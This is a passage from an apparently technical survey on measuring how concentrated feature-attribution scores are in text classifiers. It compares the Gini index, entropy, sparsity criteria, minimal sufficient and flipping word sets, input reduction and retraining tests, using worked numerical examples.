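Each share gets a weight that depends on its rank. In a ten-word text, the smallest share has a weight of 0.95, the next 0.85, and so on down to 0.05 for the largest. The weighted sum for the example is 0.187, and G is 1 minus twice that, or about 0.63. If all shares are equal, G is 0. If one word has the whole total in a text of n words, G is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.90 for ten words and gets closer to 1 as the text gets longer.

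### Counting scores above a threshold

A threshold count uses the scores directly, without converting them to shares of their total. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) compute the proportion of tokens whose score is at least 0.1 in absolute value. They call this proportion sparsity, although a higher value means a less sparse list.

If the scores in the example equal the shares, three of the ten words reach the threshold of 0.1. Doubling every score raises the count to five, and halving every score lowers it to two. The count therefore depends on how large the scores are overall, as well as on how concentrated they are in a few words. Applying the threshold to shares removes the effect of overall size, but then no more than ten words can reach it, however long the text is.

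### Texts of different length

The table gives each index for the ten-word example, for the same list with ten words of zero importance added, and for a list in which every score appears twice, as might happen if someone pasted the review in twice.

| Index | Example | Ten zeros added | Every score twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 share | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.26 |
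| Effective number, from entropy | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Effective number, from squares | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Gini index | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Kurtosis | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Proportion of scores at or above 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

If m words in a text of n words are equally important and the others have no importance, both effective numbers are m and the Gini index is 1 − m/n. The effective number is therefore a count of the important words, while the Gini index depends on the fraction of the text they make up. A classifier that relies equally on five words has an effective number of 5 whether the review has ten words or 200, but its Gini index is 0.50 for the short review and 0.975 for the long one. A count seems more natural for judging whether a classifier relies on one or two words.

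A Gini index averaged over texts of mixed length is partly a measure of their length. This matters less when two classifiers score the same words of the same texts, but the lists can still differ in length for technical reasons. Programs often pad short texts with blank positions up to a fixed length. If those positions enter the list with scores of zero, a list that grows from n to n′ entries has a new Gini index of

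G′ = 1 − (n/n′)(1 − G)

Padding the example from 10 positions to 128 raises its Gini index from 0.63 to 0.97, with no change in the classifier.

Chalasani and colleagues had the same problem with images. Most of a picture of a handwritten digit is black, so even an ordinary network gets a high Gini index on it. To test whether adversarial training makes scores more concentrated, they took the difference between the Gini indices of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on the same input. This removes the high starting point, but by the formula above, padding still shrinks the difference by a factor of n/n′. Two classifiers with Gini indices of 0.63 and 0.53 on ten words would differ by less than 0.01 after padding to 128.

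Splitting words into pieces makes the scores look less concentrated. If a transformer divides "masterpiece" into two pieces with scores of 0.25 each, the Gini index of the example falls to 0.52 and the effective number rises from 4.8 to 6.8. Someone comparing that transformer with an LSTM that reads whole words should first add up the scores of each word's pieces.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared lists of very different lengths, because some of their methods score single tokens and others score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer spans. Two sentences of 12 and 8 tokens contain 20 single tokens but form 96 pairs with one token from each sentence. For each text, they kept the same number of top scores from every method, recomputed the shares among those scores, and took the entropy. This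 makes the lists comparable in length but discards the lower scores. Keeping the top five words of the example lowers the effective number from 4.8 to 3.4. It would still be 3.4 if those five words held only a tenth of the total importance, in the same proportions to one another.

### Two lists that the indices rank differently

The indices can disagree even for texts of equal length. For example, a five-word text with one peak might have one share of 0.6 and four of 0.1, while another with two peaks might have two shares of 0.45 and three of 0.033.

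| Index | One peak | Two peaks | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 0.60 | 0.45 | One peak |
| Top-2 share | 0.70 | 0.90 | Two peaks |
| Effective number, from entropy | 3.4 | 2.9 | Two peaks |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.400 | 0.408 | Two peaks |
| Gini index | 0.40 | 0.50 | Two peaks |
| Kurtosis | 0.81 | 0.49 | One peak |

With the words sorted from least to most important, a Lorenz curve plots the fraction of total importance held by the words counted so far against the fraction of words counted. If all words are equally important, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unevenly importance is shared, the further the curve falls below that diagonal. The Gini index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

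| Words counted, from least important | One peak | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two curves cross at about 71 per cent. Before that point the two-peak list has the lower curve, because its three minor words hold almost none of the importance. The one-peak list is lower after it, because so much of its importance is in the last word. The top-1 share depends only on the height of the curve at 80 per cent, so it is higher for the one-peak list. The Gini index depends on the whole area between the curve and the line of equality, which is larger for the two-peak list.

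When two lists of equal length have curves that do not cross, entropy, squared shares, the Hoyer measure and the Gini index all rank the list with the lower curve as more concentrated. These indices can give different rankings only when the curves cross. A study that finds one classifier more concentrated than another by a single index would be more convincing if it also reported a few top-k shares, which directly give the upper end of the curve.

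### Six criteria for an index

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria to find a principled way to choose among them. In signal processing, their field, a signal is sparse when a few coefficients carry most of its energy. Four of the criteria come from research on wealth inequality, which explains their names.

| Criterion | What it demands, in terms of words |
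|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving importance from one word to a less important one, without reversing their order, lowers concentration |
| Scaling | Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes nothing |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every score lowers concentration, unless all scores were already equal |
| Cloning | Repeating the whole list of scores changes nothing |
| Bill Gates | Once one word's score is large enough, raising it further always raises concentration |
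| Babies | Adding a word of zero importance raises concentration |

The next table shows which indices meet them. The entries for the Hoyer measure, kurtosis, the threshold count and the Gini index come from Hurley and Rickard, and the others follow from the formulas. Entropy has its sign reversed so that a higher value means more concentration.

| Index | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
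|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k share | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Entropy of shares, reversed | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sum of squared shares | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hoyer measure | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Kurtosis | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Number of scores at or below a threshold | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Gini index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

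Two of these rows need a comment. Hurley and Rickard concluded that the square root of the sum of squared shares fails Rising Tide, apparently because of an algebraic error. On their own test lists, adding 0.5 to each of the scores 1, 3 and 5 lowers the measure from 0.657 to 0.637, as it should under this criterion, and the same holds for any list of unequal scores. They also reported that two versions of Shannon entropy fail all six criteria, but those versions use squared or unscaled scores, so the result does not apply to the entropy of shares.

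The Gini index passes because its formula divides by the total of the scores, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the result. The formula uses each word's rank only as a fraction of n, so repeating the list has no effect, whereas an extra zero lowers the weight of every other word and raises the index. Since the weights fall steadily with rank, any Robin Hood transfer lowers the index. Such a transfer can raise kurtosis. With scores of 0.3, 1 and 2, moving 0.01 from the middle word to the smallest raises kurtosis from 0.656 to 0.659, because the top word's square becomes a larger share of the sum of squares.

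Of the fifteen indices, only the Gini index meets all six criteria, but others could be constructed that do. For anyone who prefers entropy, dividing the effective number of words by n and subtracting the result from 1 gives an entropy-based index that also meets them. This index is 0.52 for the example, 0.76 when ten zeros are added, and 0.52 when every score in the original list is repeated.

### Which criteria suit text

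The Robin Hood property is hard to object to. If importance moves from "masterpiece" to "thin", the classifier relies less on a single word, and the index should reflect that. Scaling separates concentration from level, but it also means that a text to which the classifier barely responded, with scores of 0.002 and 0.0001, counts as much as one with scores of 0.6 and 0.03, so a study should report the level as well.

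Any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates. Suppose we move the same small fraction of each of the other words' scores to the top word. This raises concentration, by Robin Hood in reverse. If we then multiply all the scores by a constant that returns the other words to their original scores, concentration stays the same, by Scaling. Only the top word's score has changed, so raising that score alone raises concentration.

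The cloning criterion is more doubtful. Hurley and Rickard argue that as more numbers are drawn from one distribution, a measure of their sparsity should approach a fixed value. The words of a review are not drawn this way. When a reviewer writes "masterpiece" twice and the classifier uses both occurrences, one can reasonably say that it now relies on two words instead of one. Hurley and Rickard concede that the criterion is debatable for some applications, and that the Hoyer measure does as well as the Gini index when the number of coefficients is fixed.

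Babies is the criterion that fits text worst. Adding a "the" that the classifier ignores doesn't change which words it relied on, or how many, yet Babies requires the value to rise. We can't drop Babies and keep the other criteria, because Hurley and Rickard prove that Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply it. By Cloning, n + 1 copies of a list of n scores have the same concentration as the original list. Spreading each score in the last copy evenly over the matching words in the other copies raises concentration, by Robin Hood in reverse. After rescaling, the result is n copies of the original list and n zeros, which by Cloning is equivalent to the original list with one zero added.

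An index that meets Robin Hood and Scaling therefore cannot stay the same both when ignored words are added and when the list of scores is repeated. This is again the choice between a count and a fraction, and the six criteria favour the fraction. The fraction seems the wrong choice for comparing texts of different length.

All fifteen measures also ignore word order. Two important words count the same whether they are next to each other, as in "gripping masterpiece", or at opposite ends of a review.

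### Words that pull in opposite directions

Taking absolute values treats "thin" as important even though it counts against the label. This is usually reasonable, since the classifier did respond to the word. Signed scores could give negative shares, for which entropy is undefined. If the positive and negative scores nearly cancelled, dividing by their total would also make the shares very large.

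But absolute values can hide which words decided the label. Suppose the two-peak list above belongs to a classifier that simply adds up its scores, with +0.45 for one strong word, −0.45 for the other, and +0.033 for each of the three minor words. The strong words cancel, and the whole margin of 0.10 comes from the minor ones. The Gini index is 0.50, the same as if the strong words agreed. One remedy is to compute shares for the supporting words alone. If "thin" is the only opposing word in the ten-word example, this raises the share of "masterpiece" from 0.50 to 0.625 and lowers the effective number from 4.8 to 3.8. The two versions measure different things and neither is more correct, but a comparison has to use the same one throughout.

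Averaging several lists of scores before computing an index can make the result misleading. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, two attribution methods score the same two features as (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each list has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest. The same could happen with several trained copies of one network if each relies on a different single word. Averaging can also make reliance look more concentrated than it is. Scores of (0.5, 0.1) and (−0.5, 0.1) average to (0, 0.1), so all the importance appears to rest on the minor word. Computing the index for each list first and then averaging the indices avoids both errors.

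### Small scores that are only noise

When the absolute values of sampled Shapley values are summed, their small errors do not cancel and can add up to a large total in a long text.

Suppose that "masterpiece" scores 0.5 in a review of 100 words and that the other 99 words have no real importance, but each gets a positive or negative error of about 0.01. The absolute errors add up to 0.99, so the share of "masterpiece" falls from 100 per cent to 34 per cent. The Gini index falls from 0.99 to 0.33. The effective number rises from 1 to 40 by entropy, and from 1 to 8.5 by squared shares. Kurtosis falls only from 1 to 0.93.

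Hurley and Rickard count it as a strength of the Gini index that it gives small coefficients more weight than large ones, since the large ones would otherwise hide their effect. With noisy scores, this weighting becomes a weakness. Squared shares are safer here. More sampling also helps, but four times as many samples would typically only halve the errors, and the effective number from entropy would still be about 20. Setting all scores below some threshold to zero would work perfectly in this example, but Hurley and Rickard warn that a threshold is meaningful only if it is well chosen, and in a real list there is no obvious place to set it. A threshold could also remove real evidence, because a classifier that relies on many weak signs would produce a list much like this one.

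One can distinguish weak but real importance from noise by running the sampling again with a different random seed. If a word's importance is real, its score should be roughly the same in both runs.

### Indices in papers of 2025 and 2026

The Gini index, the threshold count and entropy all remain in use. Dhaini and colleagues used the Gini index and their threshold count to test whether explanations of transformer classifiers differ between sentences about men and sentences about women. They applied six attribution methods to five models, and trained each model five times. On GECO, a collection of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, the Gini index differed significantly between the sexes in 70 per cent of the runs, and the threshold count in 49.5 per cent. On a set of sentences about stereotypes, the figures were 68 and 40 per cent. In one case, where BERT classified the gender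 of the subject and the attribution method was plain gradients, the Gini index differed in all five runs and the threshold count in none, probably because the count does not change when scores shift but stay on the same side of 0.1.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, included entropy, the top-k share of positive scores and the Gini index among 23 candidate metrics, and chose entropy as one of the three they relied on. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features. Liu and Deng scored every token in the vocabulary, rather than the words of an input, by how strongly a feature promotes it. The old indices are therefore still in use, though two papers are too few to establish what most researchers do.

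Liu and Deng's entropy differs from that of Bhatt and colleagues in one important respect. They convert the top scores into shares with a softmax:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The constant τ, called the temperature, is 1 by default in their work. Softmax works without absolute values, but it gives a word with a score of zero a positive share and an opposing word a smaller one. It also fails the Scaling criterion, so the entropy depends on the scale of the scores. The table shows softmax applied to the ten-word example, with the original shares used as positive scores.

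| Conversion | Share of "masterpiece" | Effective number, from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value divided by total | 0.50 | 4.8 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.8 |

Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1. A network with larger scores can therefore look far more concentrated than one whose scores are smaller but in the same proportions. Liu and Deng report an effect of this: without a normalisation step, the entropies of their features cluster near the maximum, with a few extreme outliers.

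## Counting the words that settle a prediction

Running the classifier on shortened versions of a text can show how many words are enough to keep its label and how many must be deleted to change it. A concentration index gives neither number. Because a text has a huge number of shortened versions, the methods for finding the smallest counts all use shortcuts instead of testing every one.

### The smallest flipping set

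Li and colleagues write the search for a flipping set as a minimisation problem. If L(e) is the label that the classifier gives to the text e, and D is a set of words to remove, the task is to find

min |D| subject to L(e − D) ≠ L(e)

Trying every single word, then every pair, and so on would find the answer, but the number of sets grows too fast. A review of 120 words contains 7,140 pairs of words and about 191 million sets of five. Testing all sets of up to five words would take about 199 million runs of the classifier, or 55 hours for one review at a thousand runs per second. Theory also gives reason to doubt that a general shortcut exists. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the explanation queries it studies are strictly harder to answer for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural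 network, than for a class of decision diagrams. Such results concern the hardest cases, so a particular review may still be easy.

Li and colleagues settle for an approximate answer. They train a second network, called a policy, to choose the words to remove. The policy goes through the text, takes in the classifier's internal vector at each word, and outputs a probability of removing that word. A random draw from these probabilities gives a set D, the classifier labels what remains, and the policy receives the reward

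R = (1/|D|) × [1 if the label changed, 0 if not] − γ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if word t is removed and 0 if it is kept, and the sum runs over neighbouring words in the same sentence. Training makes a set of removals more likely if its reward is higher than another network predicted, and less likely if it is lower. The classifier stays fixed during training.

Before the γ term is subtracted, the reward is 1 for changing the label by removing one word, 0.5 for two, 0.10 for ten and 0.09 for eleven. Removing a second word therefore lowers the reward far more than removing an eleventh. The γ term subtracts a fixed amount for each switch between keeping and removing words, which favours removing whole phrases. Suppose γ is 0.1 and removing two separate words from the middle of a sentence would change the label. That takes four switches, so the reward is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10. If removing a three-word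 phrase also changes the label, it takes only two switches and earns 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13, so the reward is higher for removing three words than two. Phrases are easier to read, but the number of words removed is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest set whose removal changes the label. Li and colleagues, who used the method on hotel reviews, present sample reviews with the erased words marked but give no average set sizes.

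Serrano and Smith (2019) count how many important words must be removed before the prediction changes. Removing words in order of their scores takes much less computation than training a policy to choose them, and the count is an upper limit on the smallest number of words whose removal would change the prediction. With erasure scores, this limit can be far too high for a review that repeats its praise, because each repeated word scores close to zero and is removed late.

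The size of a flipping set also depends on the labels. If a classifier predicts a rating from 1 to 5, any change in the rating counts as a flip, even one from 5 to 4. Flipping a rating therefore usually takes fewer deletions than flipping a prediction between positive and negative, so counts from the two kinds of task are not comparable.

### The smallest sufficient set

Carter and colleagues search for sufficient sets by backward selection. Their procedure applies to texts for which the classifier's output f is at least a threshold τ.

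1. Mask each word in turn to see what happens to f, then permanently mask the word whose absence leaves f highest.
2. Repeat this with the words that are left until every word is masked, and record the order.
3. Starting from the fully masked text, restore the words in reverse order, the last masked word first, until f reaches τ. The restored words are a sufficient set.
4. Mask that set and repeat the first three steps on the other words. Stop when those words together no longer bring f up to τ.

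Masking a word means replacing its vector with the average vector in the data. Carter and colleagues found that using random values drawn from the data instead changed the predictions about as much as using the average, while using zeros changed them more.

Masking continues after f has fallen below τ because f can rise again. In the film-review sentence, masking "but" might let "thin" pull the probability below τ, and masking "thin" next might bring it back up.

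Classifier C from the first section shows how much the result depends on τ. It gave "gripping masterpiece" a probability of 0.95, "masterpiece" alone 0.94, "gripping" alone 0.60 and the empty text 0.20. The procedure masks "gripping" first because that leaves the higher probability, and then masks "masterpiece". When it restores words, it starts with "masterpiece".

| Threshold τ | Sufficient sets found | Smallest number of words whose removal takes f below τ |
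|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | "masterpiece"; "gripping" | 2 |
| 0.85 | "masterpiece" | 1 |
| 0.95 | "gripping masterpiece" | 1 |

Carter and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.85 for positive aroma in beer reviews. Their word counts therefore can't be compared directly with counts from a test that only requires the label to stay the same, which means a threshold of 0.5 when there are two labels.

The first pass over a review of 120 words takes 7,260 runs of the classifier, a tiny fraction of what exhaustive search needs, but the guarantee is weaker. Dropping any single word from a returned set takes f below τ, yet a smaller sufficient set may exist elsewhere in the text. Suppose a review consists of "truly gripping masterpiece", with τ at 0.85. "Masterpiece" alone gives 0.90, "truly gripping" gives 0.95, and neither "truly" nor "gripping" is enough alone. If masking "masterpiece" leaves a higher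 output than masking either other word, the procedure masks it first and returns "truly gripping" as the first set and "masterpiece" as the second. The smallest set in the whole collection is therefore a better estimate of the minimum number of words needed than the first set.

If the fully masked text already reaches τ, the procedure returns an empty set because no word is needed. For example, classifier C gives an empty text a 0.80 probability of being negative, so at a threshold of 0.5 a negative review has a sufficient set of zero words. Another classifier might label an empty text positive. An average over all reviews would mix real counts with zeros that reflect each classifier's default label, so it is safer to report the two labels separately.

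### Effective complexity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, start from a list of importance scores and ask how far down the list one has to go. Their measure, effective complexity, keeps the k words with the largest absolute scores and fills the other positions at random. It is the smallest k for which the expected loss stays below a chosen tolerance ε:

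k* = min k such that E[ℓ(y*, f(top k words kept, the rest random))] < ε

Here y* is the original output, and ℓ measures how far the new output differs from it. Each group contains the one before it, so a text of n words has only n such groups to test, and the count can be no better than the ranking that produced them.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a convolutional network to sort news by topic, with 89 per cent accuracy, and applied three attribution methods to one excerpt about men accused of plotting a coup. All three methods gave nonzero scores to 25 words. Effective complexity was 17 with plain gradients, 13 with gradient times input and 6 with integrated gradients. The six words from integrated gradients included "coup", "equatorial guinea" and "breaching". They then kept each method's group of words and replaced the rest of the excerpt with random words from the dataset. The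 predicted label stayed the same in 77, 75 and 76 per cent of the resulting texts, respectively, so the six words preserved the label about as often as the seventeen.

The classifier and the text were the same each time, so the spread from 6 to 17 comes from the attribution methods. Someone who used plain gradients for one architecture and integrated gradients for another could find a large difference between the two where none exists. About a quarter of the refilled texts changed label, so six words were enough only on average.

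Gradient times input ranked single words better than integrated gradients did. The rank correlation between a word's score and the loss from replacing that word alone was 0.35 for gradient times input and 0.20 for integrated gradients. Predicting the effect of replacing each word is a different task from finding a group of words that is enough to settle the prediction.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency as curves

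Both counts require a cutoff. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency of DeYoung and colleagues, introduced in the first section, do without one. With m(x)ⱼ for the probability of the predicted label j, and r for a chosen group of words, the formulas are

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

The size of r still has to come from somewhere. One option in their benchmark is the average number of words that people marked as evidence in the dataset. The other is to take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words by importance score and average the results:

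(1/6) Σₖ₌₀⁵ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x without rₖ)ⱼ]

The term for k = 0 stands for the full text, from which nothing has gone. The average for sufficiency has the same form.

This kind of average can hide when a prediction changes. Suppose the full text has a probability of 1. If the probability is 0.24 lower at all five stages, the average is 0.20 and the label never changes. If the falls are instead 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1.0, the average is still 0.20, but the label changes once half the words are gone. Reporting the value at each stage would show the difference.

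DeYoung and colleagues tested several rankings on a classifier that feeds BERT's vectors into a bidirectional LSTM. The table gives the average falls for film reviews and e-SNLI sentence pairs.

| Order of words | Film reviews, top words removed | Film reviews, only top words kept | e-SNLI, top words removed | e-SNLI, only top words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
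| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

For film reviews, the predicted probability falls only slightly when the classifier sees just LIME's top words, and also when those words are removed. The rest of the review evidently contains enough evidence to support most of the prediction. On e-SNLI, removing the top words lowers the probability far more, and keeping them alone is not enough to maintain it. Part of this difference comes from length. The film reviews average 774 tokens and the e-SNLI pairs 16, so the top 1 per cent is about eight tokens in a review and less than one in a sentence pair.

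Sufficiency can also be negative. On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, LIME's value was −0.079, so the probability of the predicted label rose on average when most of the text was missing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such measures, gives both formulas with absolute values, which would make a rise of 0.08 look like a fall of 0.08. It also warns that the values used to fill the removed positions significantly affect the results.

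### Why one count is not enough

A review with redundant evidence has a small sufficient set and a large flipping set. Suppose a review contains m words of praise, and a classifier labels it positive exactly when at least t of them are present. The smallest sufficient set then has t words. To change the label, we must leave at most t − 1 words of praise, so the smallest flipping set has m − t + 1 words. The table uses m = 5. The five words are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of one fifth.

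| Words of praise required | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest flipping set | Effective number from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Which classifier relies on the fewest words depends on the measure. It is the one that requires one word of praise if we use only sufficient sets, and the one that requires all five if we use only flipping sets. The effective number is the same for all the classifiers, so a study that reports only a concentration index would find no difference between them.

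The sets that Carter and colleagues' procedure returns also limit the size of the smallest flipping set, if removing a word means masking it and flipping means taking f below τ. Carter and colleagues prove that masking all the sets together takes f below τ, so the total number of words in them is an upper limit. If restoring a word never lowers f, any sufficient set left untouched keeps f at τ or above, so a flipping set must include at least one word from every sufficient set. The sets do not overlap, so a review with three of them has a smallest flipping set of at least three words. Real classifiers can violate the condition for this lower limit, since restoring "thin" may well lower the probability of a positive label.

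### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that very few words can settle a prediction. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word with the lowest gradient-times-input score, recomputing the scores after each removal, for as long as the prediction stays the same. To reach shorter texts, they also used beam search, which follows up to five partly shortened versions at once and may remove any of the five lowest-scoring words at each step.

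They applied it to three tasks. In SQuAD, a network finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it labels pairs of sentences in the same way as in MNLI. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI. All three networks used LSTMs to read the text.

For the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the network still gave the correct answer when only "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In SNLI, "Two man is dancing on the street" could be cut to "dancing" and still be classified as contradicting a sentence about a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. On average, 1.50 words remained in SNLI, 2.27 in SQuAD and 2.30 in VQA.

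Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task that the network had got right. One group saw the original texts and another saw the shortened ones. The SQuAD score is F1, which measures the overlap between the answer given and the correct one. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | People, original text | People, shortened text | People, shortened text after entropy training |
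|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 |

The network classified all the shortened texts correctly, because the method stops shortening a text before the answer changes. When people saw each shortened text beside one of equal length made by deleting words at random, they chose between them almost evenly, so the words that were enough for the network looked almost arbitrary to human readers.

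The last column comes from networks that Feng and colleagues trained further, so that they would be uncertain about fragments. The additional training maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

where x is a full text with correct label y, x̃ is a text shortened by input reduction, and H is the entropy of the output probabilities. Entropy here measures the network's uncertainty about the label, not the spread of importance over words.

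| Task | Words left before | Words left after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |

Accuracy on full texts hardly changed, but the number of words left in SQuAD questions more than doubled. One question that had been reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training in the same way on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

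### From one sufficient word to reliance on that word

These results don't show that the SNLI network relied on "dancing" when it labelled the full sentence. A classifier could, for example, label every text of fewer than three words positive and add up the evidence from all the words in any longer text. Any one word in a favourable review, even "the", would then be sufficient for the positive label, although the classifier used the whole review to label it.

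The results of entropy training suggest that something like this accounts for part of the effect. If 2.27 words were the amount of evidence that the SQuAD network used in a full question, it would be surprising for that amount to double with almost no change in accuracy. The training probably changed mainly how the network responds to fragments. Equal accuracy does not prove this, since a network can reach the same answers in a different way.

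Input reduction also often finds several shortened texts of the same minimum length for one input. If either of two words is enough on its own, sufficiency gives no reason to name one of them as the word the network relied on. The words that remain after reduction are also not the ones that erasure ranks highest in the full text.

One SQuAD paragraph reports where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before a match, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. "Broncos" had the lowest score of all the words in the question, so it was removed first. The network still gave the right answer with almost the same confidence, although a person could no longer tell which team the question meant. Since only that word was missing, this is good evidence that the network did not need the team's name to produce its answer, but it is harder to establish what the network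 used instead.

Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI texts to a network with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction as the original network for 81.3 per cent of them, so the effect of the remaining words is not specific to one network. Chance agreement among three labels would be about a third if both networks used the labels equally often. Both may have learned the same associations from SNLI, whose second sentences contain enough clues for a classifier to learn from them alone.

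### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

Classifiers mostly train on complete texts, so their response to a single word or a row of masks may be a poor guide to how they handle a normal sentence. Feng and colleagues compare their shortened texts to images of pure noise, which image classifiers sometimes label with high confidence. They attribute the results to overconfidence, which ordinary training does nothing to correct when the input makes no sense. Networks saved earlier in training gave similar results, so stopping sooner didn't help. Rescaling all the output probabilities, a common remedy for overconfidence, would not help either, because it does not target the shortened texts specifically.

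The objection applies to both kinds of count, but less to flipping sets. A 120-word review is still much like the training texts after losing two words, but not after losing 118. In this respect, a small flipping set is more trustworthy than a small sufficient set. Carter and colleagues nevertheless prefer sufficient sets. They argue that searching for words whose removal changes the decision can turn up adversarial artefacts, which are small changes that exploit a weakness in the network. Input reduction shows that searching for sufficient sets can also turn up such artefacts.

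The results also depend on the training data. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, labels phrases and single words as well as whole sentences. A classifier trained on all of these learns from many one-word texts, so its response to "masterpiece" alone comes from labelled examples.

### Retraining after removal

One reply to the objection is to train a network on shortened texts, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed such a test, called ROAR, in 2019. It removes the highest-scoring part of every training and test example, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls much more than it does when the same amount is removed at random, the removed parts carried information that the rest could not replace. DeYoung and colleagues describe their curves as similar to ROAR, except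 that they use the existing network at every stage.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez object that a retrained network reveals little about the original one, so ROAR measures "data interpretability, rather than model interpretability". Suppose "masterpiece" and "superb" always occur together in a set of reviews, and the original classifier uses only "masterpiece". If "masterpiece" is removed from every review, the new classifier can learn to use "superb" and do just as well. ROAR would then rate "masterpiece" as unimportant, although the original classifier depended on it completely.

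A recursive version for text partly solves this problem. It removes words in stages, retraining the classifier and computing new scores after each stage, so if the new classifier relies on "superb", it removes that word next. Accuracy should fall once all the substitutes are gone. This makes it a better test of an attribution method, but the later scores describe the retrained classifiers, so the method can't measure how many words the original classifier needed. Retraining can also introduce a new clue, because the positions of the blanks may depend on the label and a network can learn that pattern.

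### Training on masked text

A related reply is to train one classifier from the start on texts with random words masked, so that the masked texts in the test resemble its training data. The counts then describe that one classifier. But the training has to cover the kinds of masking used in the test. Hiding 15 per cent of the words during training does not prepare a classifier for a text with only one word left.

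Training on texts with words removed may also change how far the classifier relies on a few words, which is what the training is meant to help measure. If "masterpiece" is missing from some of the training copies of a review, the classifier may learn to use the other praise as well. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in the entries of word vectors. When they trained with dropout, which switches off random entries or units, importance spread more evenly over the entries.

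The size of the smallest sufficient set also depends partly on how the classifier is trained to respond to fragments. Masked training copies normally keep the label of the full text, which teaches the classifier to make its best guess from a few words and could make sufficient sets smaller. Entropy training teaches it to be uncertain about fragments, and made sufficient sets larger. For a text consisting only of "did", no response is obviously right.

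### Classifiers that read only selected words

Some classifiers are designed to avoid the problem. One network, the selector, marks certain words, and a second network assigns the label using only those words. Lei and colleagues introduced a version in 2016 that trains both networks together. It can learn from the labels alone, with an added penalty that controls the selection. The second network trains on shortened texts throughout, so they are its normal input. Nobody has to estimate afterwards which words it received.

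DeYoung and colleagues compared this design with a pipeline of two separately trained BERT models, the first of which selects whole sentences. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 here, as accuracy does. FEVER is a set of claims to check against source texts. The whole-text column gives scores for the classifier from the earlier comparison, which uses BERT vectors and a bidirectional LSTM.

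| Dataset | Whole text | Joint training, labels only | Joint training, with words marked by people | Separate BERT models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.970 | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.860 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.877 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.633 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.733 |

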